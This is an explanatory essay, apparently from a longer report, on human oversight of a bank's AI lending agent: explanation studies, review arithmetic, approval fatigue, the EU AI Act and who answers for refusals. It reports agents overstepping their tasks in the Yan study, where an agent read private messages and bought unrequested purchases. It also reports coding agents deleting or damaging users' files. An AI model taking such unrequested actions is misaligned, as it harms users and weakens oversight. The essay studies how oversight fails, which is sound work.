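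In the loan tests, five of the seven models also favoured women, by between 1.5 and 2.8 points, without mentioning it. Both versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured formally written applications. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair, and their method finds only the influences that another model proposes. A bank could run the same test on its own agent, but the results would show a tendency across many applications and would not explain why the agent refused a particular one.

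A log of the model version, inputs and settings would help an investigator rerun the case, but few applicants could use it to object. A letter listing every debt the bank counted would let the applicant dispute one of them, but debt may have had nothing to do with the refusal. A bank that has to explain the refusal, let the applicant dispute it and let an investigator rerun the case will probably need more than one text.

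### Do reasons help people catch mistakes?

Researchers have studied the job of checking most directly, and the results are mixed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with AI answers, some right and some wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice that was correct 75% of the time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used logic questions from the US law school admission test, with advice that was correct 60% of the time.

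| Experiment | Followed correct advice, without → with explanation | Corrected wrong advice, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | 67% → 78% | 22% → 17% |
| Mishra and colleagues, car prices | 70% → 75% | 40% → 38% |
| Cohen and colleagues, verbal logic | 63% → 89% | 28% → 48% |

In the first two experiments, explanations made people more likely to agree with correct advice but no better at catching errors. Participants caught slightly fewer errors when judging car prices, though this could be chance. They made more correct decisions about cars overall because the advice was usually right. A reviewer's average score can therefore improve without the reviewer getting better at catching errors, which is the bank's only reason for having a reviewer.

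The logic questions are an exception, though each group had only 20 people. A likely reason is that the page contained everything needed to check the argument, while someone reading an explanation of an obscure fact has to look elsewhere to test it. Even with the logic questions, participants failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

Cohen and colleagues also separated the effect of the answer from that of the explanation. In a study with visual puzzles, 27 participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the answer but increased after the explanation. If the bank asked its officers whether they found the agent's reasons helpful, it might be measuring this confidence.

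Links to evidence worked better in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. When answers came without an explanation, adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with correct ones from 67% to 73%. Participants also agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). A bank that asks its agent for smoother explanations might therefore remove a useful warning. It would do better to have the agent link each figure to the payslip or credit entry it came from.

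### Remedies for a biased list

The bank can start by measuring how often its agent leaves out the best plan. Suppose it approves 6,000 loans a month and draws 300 at random. A specialist compares all twelve plans for each borrower without seeing which three the agent listed. If the best plan is missing from 30 of the agent's lists, the estimated omission rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. At 15 minutes a case, this takes 75 hours a month. The bank learns of omissions only after the officers have chosen, and the review cannot detect a plan that was missing from the original twelve.

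Showing officers all twelve plans every time removes the omission, but at one minute for each of the nine extra plans, 6,000 cases would take another 900 hours a month. A button that opens the full list would take less time, but people may not press it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened any of the sources they had. Access may help more when people have time to use it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI alone did, and that more human deliberation made the results fairer.

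A "none of these" option lets an officer reject the whole list without reading the other nine plans, but it can lower accuracy. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports an experiment in which people chose labels for images from a narrowed list. Those who had to stay within the list were more accurate than those who could choose "Other". However, the researchers built the lists with a statistical method that uses images with known labels to control how often the right label is missing. The agent's three plans have no such guarantee.

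Even a well-calibrated list can exclude the right answer, so someone who would have found it alone may fail, as Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) point out in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. Their method lets a designer limit how often this happens, but reducing the harm can lower average accuracy.

People may also be reluctant to reject all the options they are given. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice suspended judgement less often, even when the advice was wrong. The share of questions they answered correctly fell by about 18 percentage points, and rewarding accuracy did not significantly change either effect. If rejecting all three plans also means filling in a form, officers will have even less reason to do it.

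Shuffling the plans takes almost no work to set up. It is especially useful if the bank replaces the officer with a second agent, since *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page greatly changed how often AI shopping agents chose it. The direction of the effect varied by model, and telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce it. Shuffling prevents any one plan from benefiting from its position month after month, but an individual borrower may still get a worse plan because it happened to come first. Shuffling also discards the agent's ranking, which may have been good.

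A second source of plans could reduce omissions more than any of these changes to the display. If two agents each miss the best plan in 10% of cases, both miss it in 1% of cases when their failures are independent, but in 10% when they fail on the same borrowers. Two models trained on similar data may well fail on the same borrowers.

How the officer sees the second opinion also matters. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants separate AI assessments of a car's photographs and its specifications alongside the overall advice. They had selected the cars so that the overall advice was equally accurate whether or not these two assessments agreed. Seeing the separate assessments made participants reject wrong advice less often, 36% of the time instead of 42%. Participants treated agreement between the assessments as confirmation, but disagreement did not change their decisions.

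If a second agent only endorses the first one's shortlist, officers may therefore check less. The bank could instead have the second agent draw up three plans without seeing the first list, then show the officer both sets in one shuffled list. The officer would then have up to six plans to compare, and the bank would have a second system to run. A simple rule that always adds the cheapest plan the borrower can afford might help as much and cost less, and it would not depend on either model's judgement.

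## Human approval and who should have the last word

Better lists and second opinions are worth paying for only if the officer who reads them decides better than the agent would have alone. That may not be so. The argument for giving the agent the last word is short:

1. The agent makes fewer mistakes than a loan officer.
2. Whoever makes fewer mistakes should decide.
3. Therefore the agent should decide.

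Suppose the bank's officers, working alone, are wrong in 7% of their refusals, and the agent is wrong in 5%. On 4,000 refusals a month, that means 280 mistakes instead of 200. If the officers stayed in charge, 80 more qualified people a month would be refused a loan, and "a human should decide" would be a weak explanation to give them.

### Is the agent really more accurate?

The bank can count these mistakes only because "wrong" here means that the applicant met the bank's own lending criteria. Checking whether the criteria pick the right people is much harder, because the bank sees whether borrowers repay, but nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An agent can therefore turn away thousands of good borrowers and still have an excellent record on the loans it made.

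Courts have the same problem with bail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 decisions that 62 judges in a large US city made between 2016 and 2020. The judges had a risk score predicting whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. They jailed some defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if free. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumes about those defendants.

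The researchers used the court's rota to narrow this range. Among defendants arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determines who gets which judge, so the judges see similar people. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show how such defendants behave when released. The researchers used these cases to estimate how the algorithm would have performed if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge. They compared at equal release rates because a judge who jails more people may see less misconduct among those she releases, even if she predicts it no better.

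A bank with many loan officers could try something similar. If it lets one agent decide every refusal, it loses this source of evidence unless it deliberately lends to a few applicants the agent would refuse.

An average can also hide a group for whom the agent is worse. Suppose 3,600 of the agent's refusals concern employees and 400 concern self-employed people. It is wrong about 108 of the employees (3%) and 92 of the self-employed (23%), while officers are wrong about 7% of each. The bank would then make the fewest mistakes by leaving employees to the agent and the self-employed to officers:

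$$108 + 0.07 \times 400 = 136$$

That is better than the agent's 200 or the officers' 280, and a comparison of the two averages would never have suggested it.

Combining people and algorithms can also create racial gaps. Judges in Kentucky differ in how closely they follow algorithmic recommendations, and Albright (2023) found that recommendations to be lenient widened the gap between the rates at which Black and white defendants received lenient bail, even among defendants with identical risk scores.

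### Why accuracy does not settle who decides

Accuracy is a reason for the bank to give the agent the right to decide, but the bank has to weigh it against other reasons. One of these concerns what happens when many organisations delegate to the same agent. Suppose a qualified applicant tries three banks. If each bank relies on its own officers, who wrongly turn away 7% of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of refusal at all three is

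$$0.07^3 \approx 0.03\%$$

or about 3 applicants in 10,000. If all three banks use one agent that wrongly turns away the same 5% of people everywhere, 500 in 10,000 cannot get a loan from any of them. Real officers read the same credit files and may share the same prejudices, so the true difference is smaller. But each bank sees only its own error rate, and by that measure all three have improved.

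Applicants may also have a claim to be heard even when the decision is correct. A court that convicts a guilty person without a trial wrongs the defendant, even though the verdict is right. Refusing a loan is less serious, but an applicant who could have explained a missed payment but was not asked has a somewhat similar complaint.

However, having a human make the decision does not guarantee that the person affected is heard. The bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues generally decided from a written report before the hearing began. The hearing usually took less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. If the bank keeps officers so that applicants can be heard, the officers have to talk to applicants rather than just sign the agent's refusals.

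### How authority changes effort

The officers had a 7% error rate when they had to decide by themselves, but they may work differently once an agent is involved. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to this situation in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*.

In their version, an AI learns what every project is worth with probability *m*, at no extra cost. A human learns it with probability *h*, which takes effort. The AI proposes the principal's favourite project, worth *B* to her. The human prefers a different one, worth only *αB* to her. Whoever has the last word picks a project if they know the facts, and otherwise accepts the other's proposal. The principal's expected payoff is

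$$u_{\text{human decides}} = h\alpha B + (1-h)mB$$

$$u_{\text{AI decides}} = mB + (1-m)h\alpha B$$

The human gets a private benefit *b* from the project he prefers and *βb* from the AI's choice, where *β* is at most 1. The AI has the knowledge to choose with probability *m*. The human works until the burden of a little more effort equals the gain he expects from it. If he has the last word, that gain is *(1 − βm)b*. If the AI has it, the gain is *(1 − m)b*, because his knowledge matters only when the AI has none. He therefore works at least as hard when he decides. When the AI decides, he may be tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel", as Athey and colleagues put it.

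The table applies these equations to the bank, using invented values: *B* = *b* = 1, *α* = 0.8, *β* = 0.5 and an effort cost of *h²*/2.

| Arrangement | Officer learns the facts | Bank's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 100% | 0.80 |
| Agent knows 60% of the time, officer decides | 70% | 0.74 |
| Agent knows 60% of the time, agent decides | 40% | 0.73 |
| Agent knows 90% of the time, officer decides | 55% | 0.85 |
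| Agent knows 90% of the time, agent decides | 10% | 0.91 |

The bank does worse with the mediocre agent than with no agent, because it loses more from the officer's reduced effort than it gains from the agent. If the bank has to use this agent, the officer should keep the last word. With the better agent, the bank does best by letting the agent decide, even though the officer then hardly works. Athey and colleagues conclude that, to keep people working, an organisation may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or even one whose proposals its staff dislike.

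That advice depends on people responding to incentives as the model assumes. In the model, the human works harder when he has the last word because he can choose the project he likes, but a salaried officer gains little from approving one stranger over another. The AI in the basic model gives either the right answer or none, whereas the lending agent always gives an answer, and its wrong refusals look just like its right ones.

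### The arithmetic of review

Now suppose the agent proposes refusals and an officer reviews each of them. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the officer catches, and *f* the share of its correct refusals that the officer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

With *e* = 5%, *d* = 40% and *f* = 3%, the officer catches 80 of the 200 wrong refusals and misses 120. She also overturns 114 of the 3,800 correct ones. The bank ends up with 234 wrong decisions, or 5.85%, which is more than the 200 it would have had without review. If she overturns only 1% of the correct refusals, the total is 120 + 38 = 158, or 3.95%, and review helps.

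A small change in *f* matters this much because there are 19 correct refusals for every wrong one. Review lowers the error rate only if

$$\frac{d}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

At an error rate of 5%, the officer reduces errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a correct one. If the agent's error rate falls to 1%, the ratio has to exceed 99. The officer who reduced errors before, with *d* = 40% and *f* = 1%, would now raise the error rate from 1% to 1.59% with no loss of skill.

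The formula counts every mistake equally. In the case where review raised the total number of mistakes, 80 qualified people got a loan because of it, but so did 114 people who did not meet the criteria. The review was worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a wrongful loan. The bank and its applicants may well disagree about how the two harms compare.

### Judges who override and teams that underperform

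Most field evidence on overrides predates current AI agents. The bail judges worked with a simple points-based score, so their results reflect older technology, but they come from real decisions. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues estimate that misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm alone at the same release rate.

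About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than chance. The better and weaker judges had similar years of experience and overrode similar numbers of recommendations. In a survey described in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the better judges put more weight on facts the algorithm lacked, such as drug problems and ability to pay bail, while the weaker ones put more weight on race and other demographic factors. The weaker judges also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case about a defendant arrested for a serious felony while on release.

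The study's estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, which makes it hard to fix the problem by letting only those judges override. A bank with a few dozen officers would face the same difficulty.

Laboratory research from the same period is also discouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding comparison, since a team can beat the person and still lose to the AI. MIT Sloan reports that combinations did best where people outperformed the AI by themselves and in tasks that involved creating content. Almost all of the AI systems tested are now obsolete, so the average is weak evidence about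 today's agents. The better results where people were stronger are still a warning, because people no longer outperform the AI on many tasks.

Some combinations of people and AI do work. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because their different mistakes cancelled out. But these groups pooled several diagnoses, while the bank's officer sees one proposal and accepts or rejects it. The bank could come closer to pooling judgments by having an officer judge some files before seeing the agent's answer and send disagreements to a colleague, though this would take many more hours.

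### How often people catch a wrong answer

An officer who sees the AI's answer first may not form her own judgement. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* and tested it in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants answered seven questions, each designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others.

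In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with it scored 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Having it also raised their confidence by 11.7 percentage points.

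The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per question. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on questions where it was wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group.

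So pay and feedback help, though participants still followed most of the bad advice. A bank would struggle to provide the same feedback, because its officers rarely find out that they have refused a good borrower. Participants also faced trick questions, and the chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than the lending agent.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the unnecessary ones and 94.1% of the necessary ones.

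Both studies measured how often people rejected bad proposals (*d*) and good ones (*f*), so their results can be used in the review formula. By that formula, review helps when the agent's error rate is above *f*/(*d* + *f*).

| Reviewers | Bad proposals rejected (*d*) | Good proposals rejected (*f*) | Review helps if the agent's error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 20% | 7% | 27% |
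| Shaw and Nave, with pay and feedback | 42% | 8% | 16% |
| Yan, approving every action | 60% | 6% | 9% |

None of these groups would improve on an agent that is wrong 5% of the time. This calculation is rough, because people would probably reject fewer proposals, right or wrong, if errors were rarer, and someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one. Among Yan's participants approving every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm their flight, and some may have been happy with the call even though they hadn't asked for it. But the studies do show why an agent with a low error rate is difficult to supervise usefully.

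### Approval as a habit

The newest figures come from coding agents, which ask permission before running commands on a user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor replace one request per session with a clearly dangerous command for 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

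An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has made it the default for many users in place of manual approval. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where their own files were not at risk. The announcement doesn't report how many safe commands the automated check wrongly blocks, so the comparison lacks *f*. Even so, the gap between 14% and 89% is too large to attribute to artificial conditions alone.

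Programmers describe their own habits more favourably. In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission requests said they read them carefully. Another 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time (respondents could pick several answers). About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A bank that relied on its officers' accounts of how carefully they read would also be relying on self-reports.

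Letting people set rules in advance may not save their attention for what matters. Yan asked one group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions they saw, more than the group that had to approve everything. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the first group's rules determined which requests they saw. Still, the result suggests that people who ask to be consulted may still approve unnecessary actions.

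Experienced users seem to move from approving steps to watching for problems. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they let the agent run longer without approving each step but interrupt it more often. Interrupting can work when someone is watching and the action takes a while. It would not help an applicant if the agent sent the refusal letter as soon as it made the decision.

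### What real approval requires

For a signature to count as approval, the person signing needs information, time, competence, the power to refuse, and no penalty for refusing.

To make an informed decision, the person approving an action needs to see what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the user had too little information because the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also approves whatever the script contains. The bank's equivalent is a screen that shows only "Refuse: risk 11%" and a button. Links to the payslips and credit entries would give the officer something to check, as the evidence on explanations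 suggested.

How much people are asked to approve at once may also matter. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Users often reject a plan because they want a different one, so this does not show that they catch 13 times as many dangers. But people can form an opinion about a plan more easily than about a single request.

Spending five minutes on each of 4,000 refusals a month, enough to check the main figures against their sources, would take 333 hours, or roughly two full-time officers. Reading each file in full would take half an hour, or 2,000 hours a month, and the bank would need about a dozen full-time officers. A bank that budgets for neither can expect most of its officers' approvals of these refusals to be formalities.

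Competence includes knowing where the agent tends to fail. An officer who knows that the agent misjudges self-employed applicants can spend her time on those files. The judges' results show that experience and permission to override are not enough.

The power to refuse has to work in practice. If the officer can accept a proposal with one click but has to write a memo to her manager to reject it, then on a busy day the software's design, rather than her judgment, will determine the outcome.

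The penalty for disagreeing with a recommendation can be subtle, and people will act on the blame they expect, whether or not they should bear it. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how adding bail recommendations in Kentucky changed judges' decisions even though the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright estimates that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, probably because a judge who followed the recommendation had less to fear if the defendant reoffended. Loan officers have a similar reason to agree with an agent if the bank investigates defaults on loans they approved against the agent's advice but never investigates refusals they signed.

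### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though neither article's duties apply yet.

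Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers most of what real approval requires, though it sets no minimum time per case and does not protect an officer who refuses often. It requires people to approve each decision only for certain biometric identification systems, where two people must confirm a match. A bank could therefore comply with Article 14 by monitoring an agent that rejects applicants on its own, although it would still have to satisfy the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

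The article's main weakness is that it describes what overseers must be able to do but sets no standard for how well they do it. An officer could have the training, the authority and a working stop button, and still catch only one wrong refusal in twenty. A regulator might argue that such oversight is not "effective", but would need evidence of how many errors the officer misses.

### Measuring review with planted errors

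The bank can get this evidence by planting errors, as Anthropic did. It takes 100 old files from applicants who clearly met the criteria, attaches a refusal to each in the agent's usual style, and mixes them into the officers' queue over a month. It sends no letters for the planted files. If officers overturn 40 of the 100 refusals, *d* is about 40%, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. The earlier trial with falsely low scores used this method once, to test who effectively decides. Repeating it every month shows whether officers' attention is fading.

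*f* has to be measured differently because it is small. Testing officers on 300 correct refusals could produce an estimate of 3% with a plausible range from 1% to 5%, and review helps at some rates in that range but does harm at others. A better method is to have a specialist recheck every refusal the officers overturn. In the example where review made things worse, officers overturned 194 refusals a month, so rechecking them at half an hour each would take 97 hours.

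Planted errors have to resemble real ones, because officers will catch obvious ones and miss the rest. If there are too many, officers will start to expect them and read more carefully than usual. That might be welcome, but the test would no longer measure their usual review. Ordinary refusals never give officers the kind of feedback that helped participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Telling officers immediately after each planted file whether they caught the error would supply some of it.

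The results are a poor basis for judging individuals, at least at first. An officer who catches four of ten planted errors might have a true detection rate between about 12% and 74%. If her bonus depends on the score, she also has a reason to overturn anything doubtful, and doing so would raise *f*.

Suppose the test shows that officers catch 10% of wrong refusals and overturn 1% of correct ones. Review then raises the error rate from 5% to 5.45% and takes 333 paid hours a month. The bank could give officers more time and better information and test them again. Or it could stop reviewing every refusal and use those hours for applicants who object, giving 400 of them 50 minutes each with someone who can change the result. That would at least let them be heard, but it wouldn't help wrongly refused applicants who never object because they assume the bank was right.

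## Interested parties and who answers for a decision

An applicant who objects to a lending agent's decision needs to know who answers for it, and several parties could. Suppose a bank rents its language model from a developer and buys lending software built on that model from another company. The bank's head of consumer lending runs the service, and officers review the refusals. When a wrongly refused applicant asks what happened, the officer says the agent recommended the refusal. The software company says it only supplies a tool, and the developer says it has never seen the application. All three statements are true, but nobody has accepted responsibility for the refusal, and the applicant still has no loan.

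### Nine parties to a refusal

An interested party is anyone who builds, runs, uses or answers for an agent, or who is affected by its decisions. Some parties can claim only notice (being told what is happening). Others can claim a say (a chance to make their case to someone who can act on it), a veto (the power to prevent the action) or a remedy (correction or compensation).

| Party | What it knows | What it can stop | What it can fairly claim |
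|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's general test results, but nothing about the applicant | New releases, or a customer's access to the model | Notice of serious failures |
| System provider (the software company) | How the software instructs the model and which tools it connects | The software, at every bank that uses it | Notice of failures and of changes the bank makes |
| Deployer (the bank) | Its lending criteria, records and overall results | Any refusal, or the whole agent | Notice of model changes, a veto over installing them, and a remedy from suppliers at fault |
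| Business owner (the head of consumer lending) | Error rates and complaints, if staff report them | The agent's use in lending | A veto over launch and later changes |
| Reviewer (the loan officer) | The file on the screen | One refusal at a time | Notice of the agent's known weaknesses, and a say in the workload |
| Customer with an agent of their own | What they asked for, but perhaps not what their agent sent | Their own agent | Notice of what it agreed to, a veto over commitments, and a remedy if it exceeds its instructions |
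| Platform acted upon (such as a credit agency's database) | Whose credentials made a request, but not why | Access to its own system | Notice that an agent is calling and for whom, and a veto over access |
| Applicant | Their own finances | Nothing, short of withdrawing the application | Notice, a say and a remedy |
| Third parties (such as a partner who would share the flat) | Often nothing | Nothing | A remedy if the bank used false information about them |

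The last column is a judgement about fairness, and the law does not back every entry. The column gives the applicant a say but no veto, because a veto over refusals would oblige the bank to lend to every applicant. The applicant may be the only one who knows that the credit file still lists a loan repaid last year, so a say helps the bank decide accurately as well as protecting the applicant's interests.

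Third parties' claims are harder to judge. An applicant's partner may lose the flat too, but telling the partner about the refusal could breach the applicant's privacy, and the bank cannot consult everyone a loan might affect. The partner's claim is much stronger if the agent counted the partner's debts when it assessed the application.

Reviewers have legitimate interests of their own, though plans like this usually treat them only as a safeguard. If the bank knows that 23% of the agent's refusals of self-employed applicants are wrong and doesn't tell the officers who review them, those officers have to answer for a weakness they had no way to see.

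The newest complication is a customer who uses an agent of their own. Suppose an applicant lets a personal agent borrow up to €5,000 at no more than 8% interest, and it accepts a loan at 7.9% with a €400 fee. The agent stayed within its limits, but the applicant would have refused the loan. The applicant could have set a better limit, the agent's supplier could have made the agent count fees, and the bank could have asked a person to confirm.

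The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, wants firms to work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what the agent may do, what consents exist and where the customer can get help (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities this could create, according to the same article. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that the regulator's separate advice to consumers describes two ways to delegate: approving each transaction or setting limits in advance.

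A bank can check those limits only if it can tell who set them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Mills Review, a study of AI in finance for the FCA, calls for verifiable identities for both the agent and the person behind it. The UK does not yet define an agent's identity, and the review expects private standards to fill the gap, though they may not be compatible with each other.

### Four tests for an accountable party

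Many parties have an interest in a decision, but far fewer can answer for it. An accountable party is the named person or body that must explain a decision, answer for it and put it right. Four tests show whether a candidate really fits:

1. It could have known that the decision was wrong, or that decisions of this kind often would be.
2. It could have stopped the decision before it took effect.
3. It can repair the result.
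4. It must answer, because someone can demand an explanation and impose consequences.

A party that has to answer for a decision but meets none of the other tests is a scapegoat. If a party meets all the other tests but never has to answer, it can leave the problem alone without consequences.

The tests often point to different parties. Suppose the developer releases an update that makes the model more cautious about irregular incomes, and the bank's wrong refusals rise from 10 to 15 each working day. The developer's own testing showed the extra caution. The software company could have kept the old release, but its system installed the new one automatically. Only the bank hears from the applicants and can reverse the refusals. If the bank takes 15 working days to learn of the change from their complaints, it will have wrongly refused 75 more people than it would have under the old release.

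The tests divide responsibility differently in the PocketOS deletion. PocketOS did not know what its access token allowed, while Railway had designed the tokens and could have made its system require confirmation. But PocketOS had to answer to the car-rental companies that relied on the data, because they were its customers.

A contract can let the bank meet all the tests. It could require 30 days' notice of any new release, the right to try the release on old files, and the right to keep the previous version in the meantime. The bank, which already has to answer for the change, would then also know about it and be able to stop it. A small bank may not have enough bargaining power to get these terms from a large developer. If it doesn't, it has a reason to delegate less.

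### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with some machines no party can pass the tests of knowledge and control, however carefully people write their contracts. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had control over it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has picked up from data and experience, as well as on what its makers wrote.
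3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot predict or control what it will do.
4. So they are not responsible for what it does.
5. The machine is not a fit subject of responsibility either.
6. For some harms, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society would have to give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The third step is doubtful for the lending agent. The bank cannot predict which applicants the agent will wrongly refuse, but it knows there will be about 200 a month. A food manufacturer is in the same position if it knows one jar in 10,000 is contaminated but not which one. Both have chosen to run a process with a known rate of harm and can be responsible for that choice.

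This reply does not cover kinds of failure that nobody had reason to look for. A bank might once have said it had no reason to check whether religion influenced its agent's decisions, but that excuse is much weaker since the tests by Arcuschin and colleagues. An operator ought to foresee more kinds of failure as other people publish what went wrong.

Other critics argue that responsibility does not always require foresight and control. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates blame for a harm from the duty to explain it, the duty of public bodies to account for their decisions, and the duty to prevent future harm. The law already separates them in places. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence at work even if it chose and supervised the employee carefully. By the same reasoning, the bank can owe an applicant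 an explanation and a corrected decision even when nobody deserves blame.

That leaves a gap in blame, which Danaher calls a "retribution gap" in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). He warns that people who want to punish someone may pick a scapegoat. Matthias's argument succeeds only for blame, and only for failures that were unforeseeable. An organisation can still settle in advance who will explain the harm and repair it.

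### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

With commercial agents, there are more often too many parties who could answer for a decision than too few. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this as the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it.

Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%. An applicant's estimate should be 8%. A stale credit record adds one percentage point, the model's caution about irregular income adds another, and the software's treatment of a missing payslip adds a third:

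$$8 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 11\%$$

Any one of these errors alone would have given an estimate of 9%, and the applicant would have got the loan. The credit agency, the developer and the software company can therefore each truthfully say that its own mistake was harmless by itself. But if any one of them had avoided its mistake, the estimate would have been 10% and the bank would have lent.

It makes more sense for the bank to answer for the whole refusal than to divide responsibility into thirds, since the bank combined the inputs and chose the cutoff. The bank can then recover its costs from the suppliers. This arrangement does not depend on working out each company's share of the blame. Dividing responsibility would leave the applicant pursuing three companies, two of which they have probably never heard of.

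Without an arrangement like this, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, despite having had little control.

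The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is a hard case for this idea. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. US accident investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. The investigators named the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone, as the immediate cause. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little about operators' inattention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

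Vasquez was partly responsible, because an attentive driver might have braked. But Uber knew more about the system's weaknesses, had far more time to act on them and had designed the job, which was to watch a machine that usually worked. A bank that asks an officer to check 100 refusals a day has designed a similar job and should expect some inattention.

### Whom people blame

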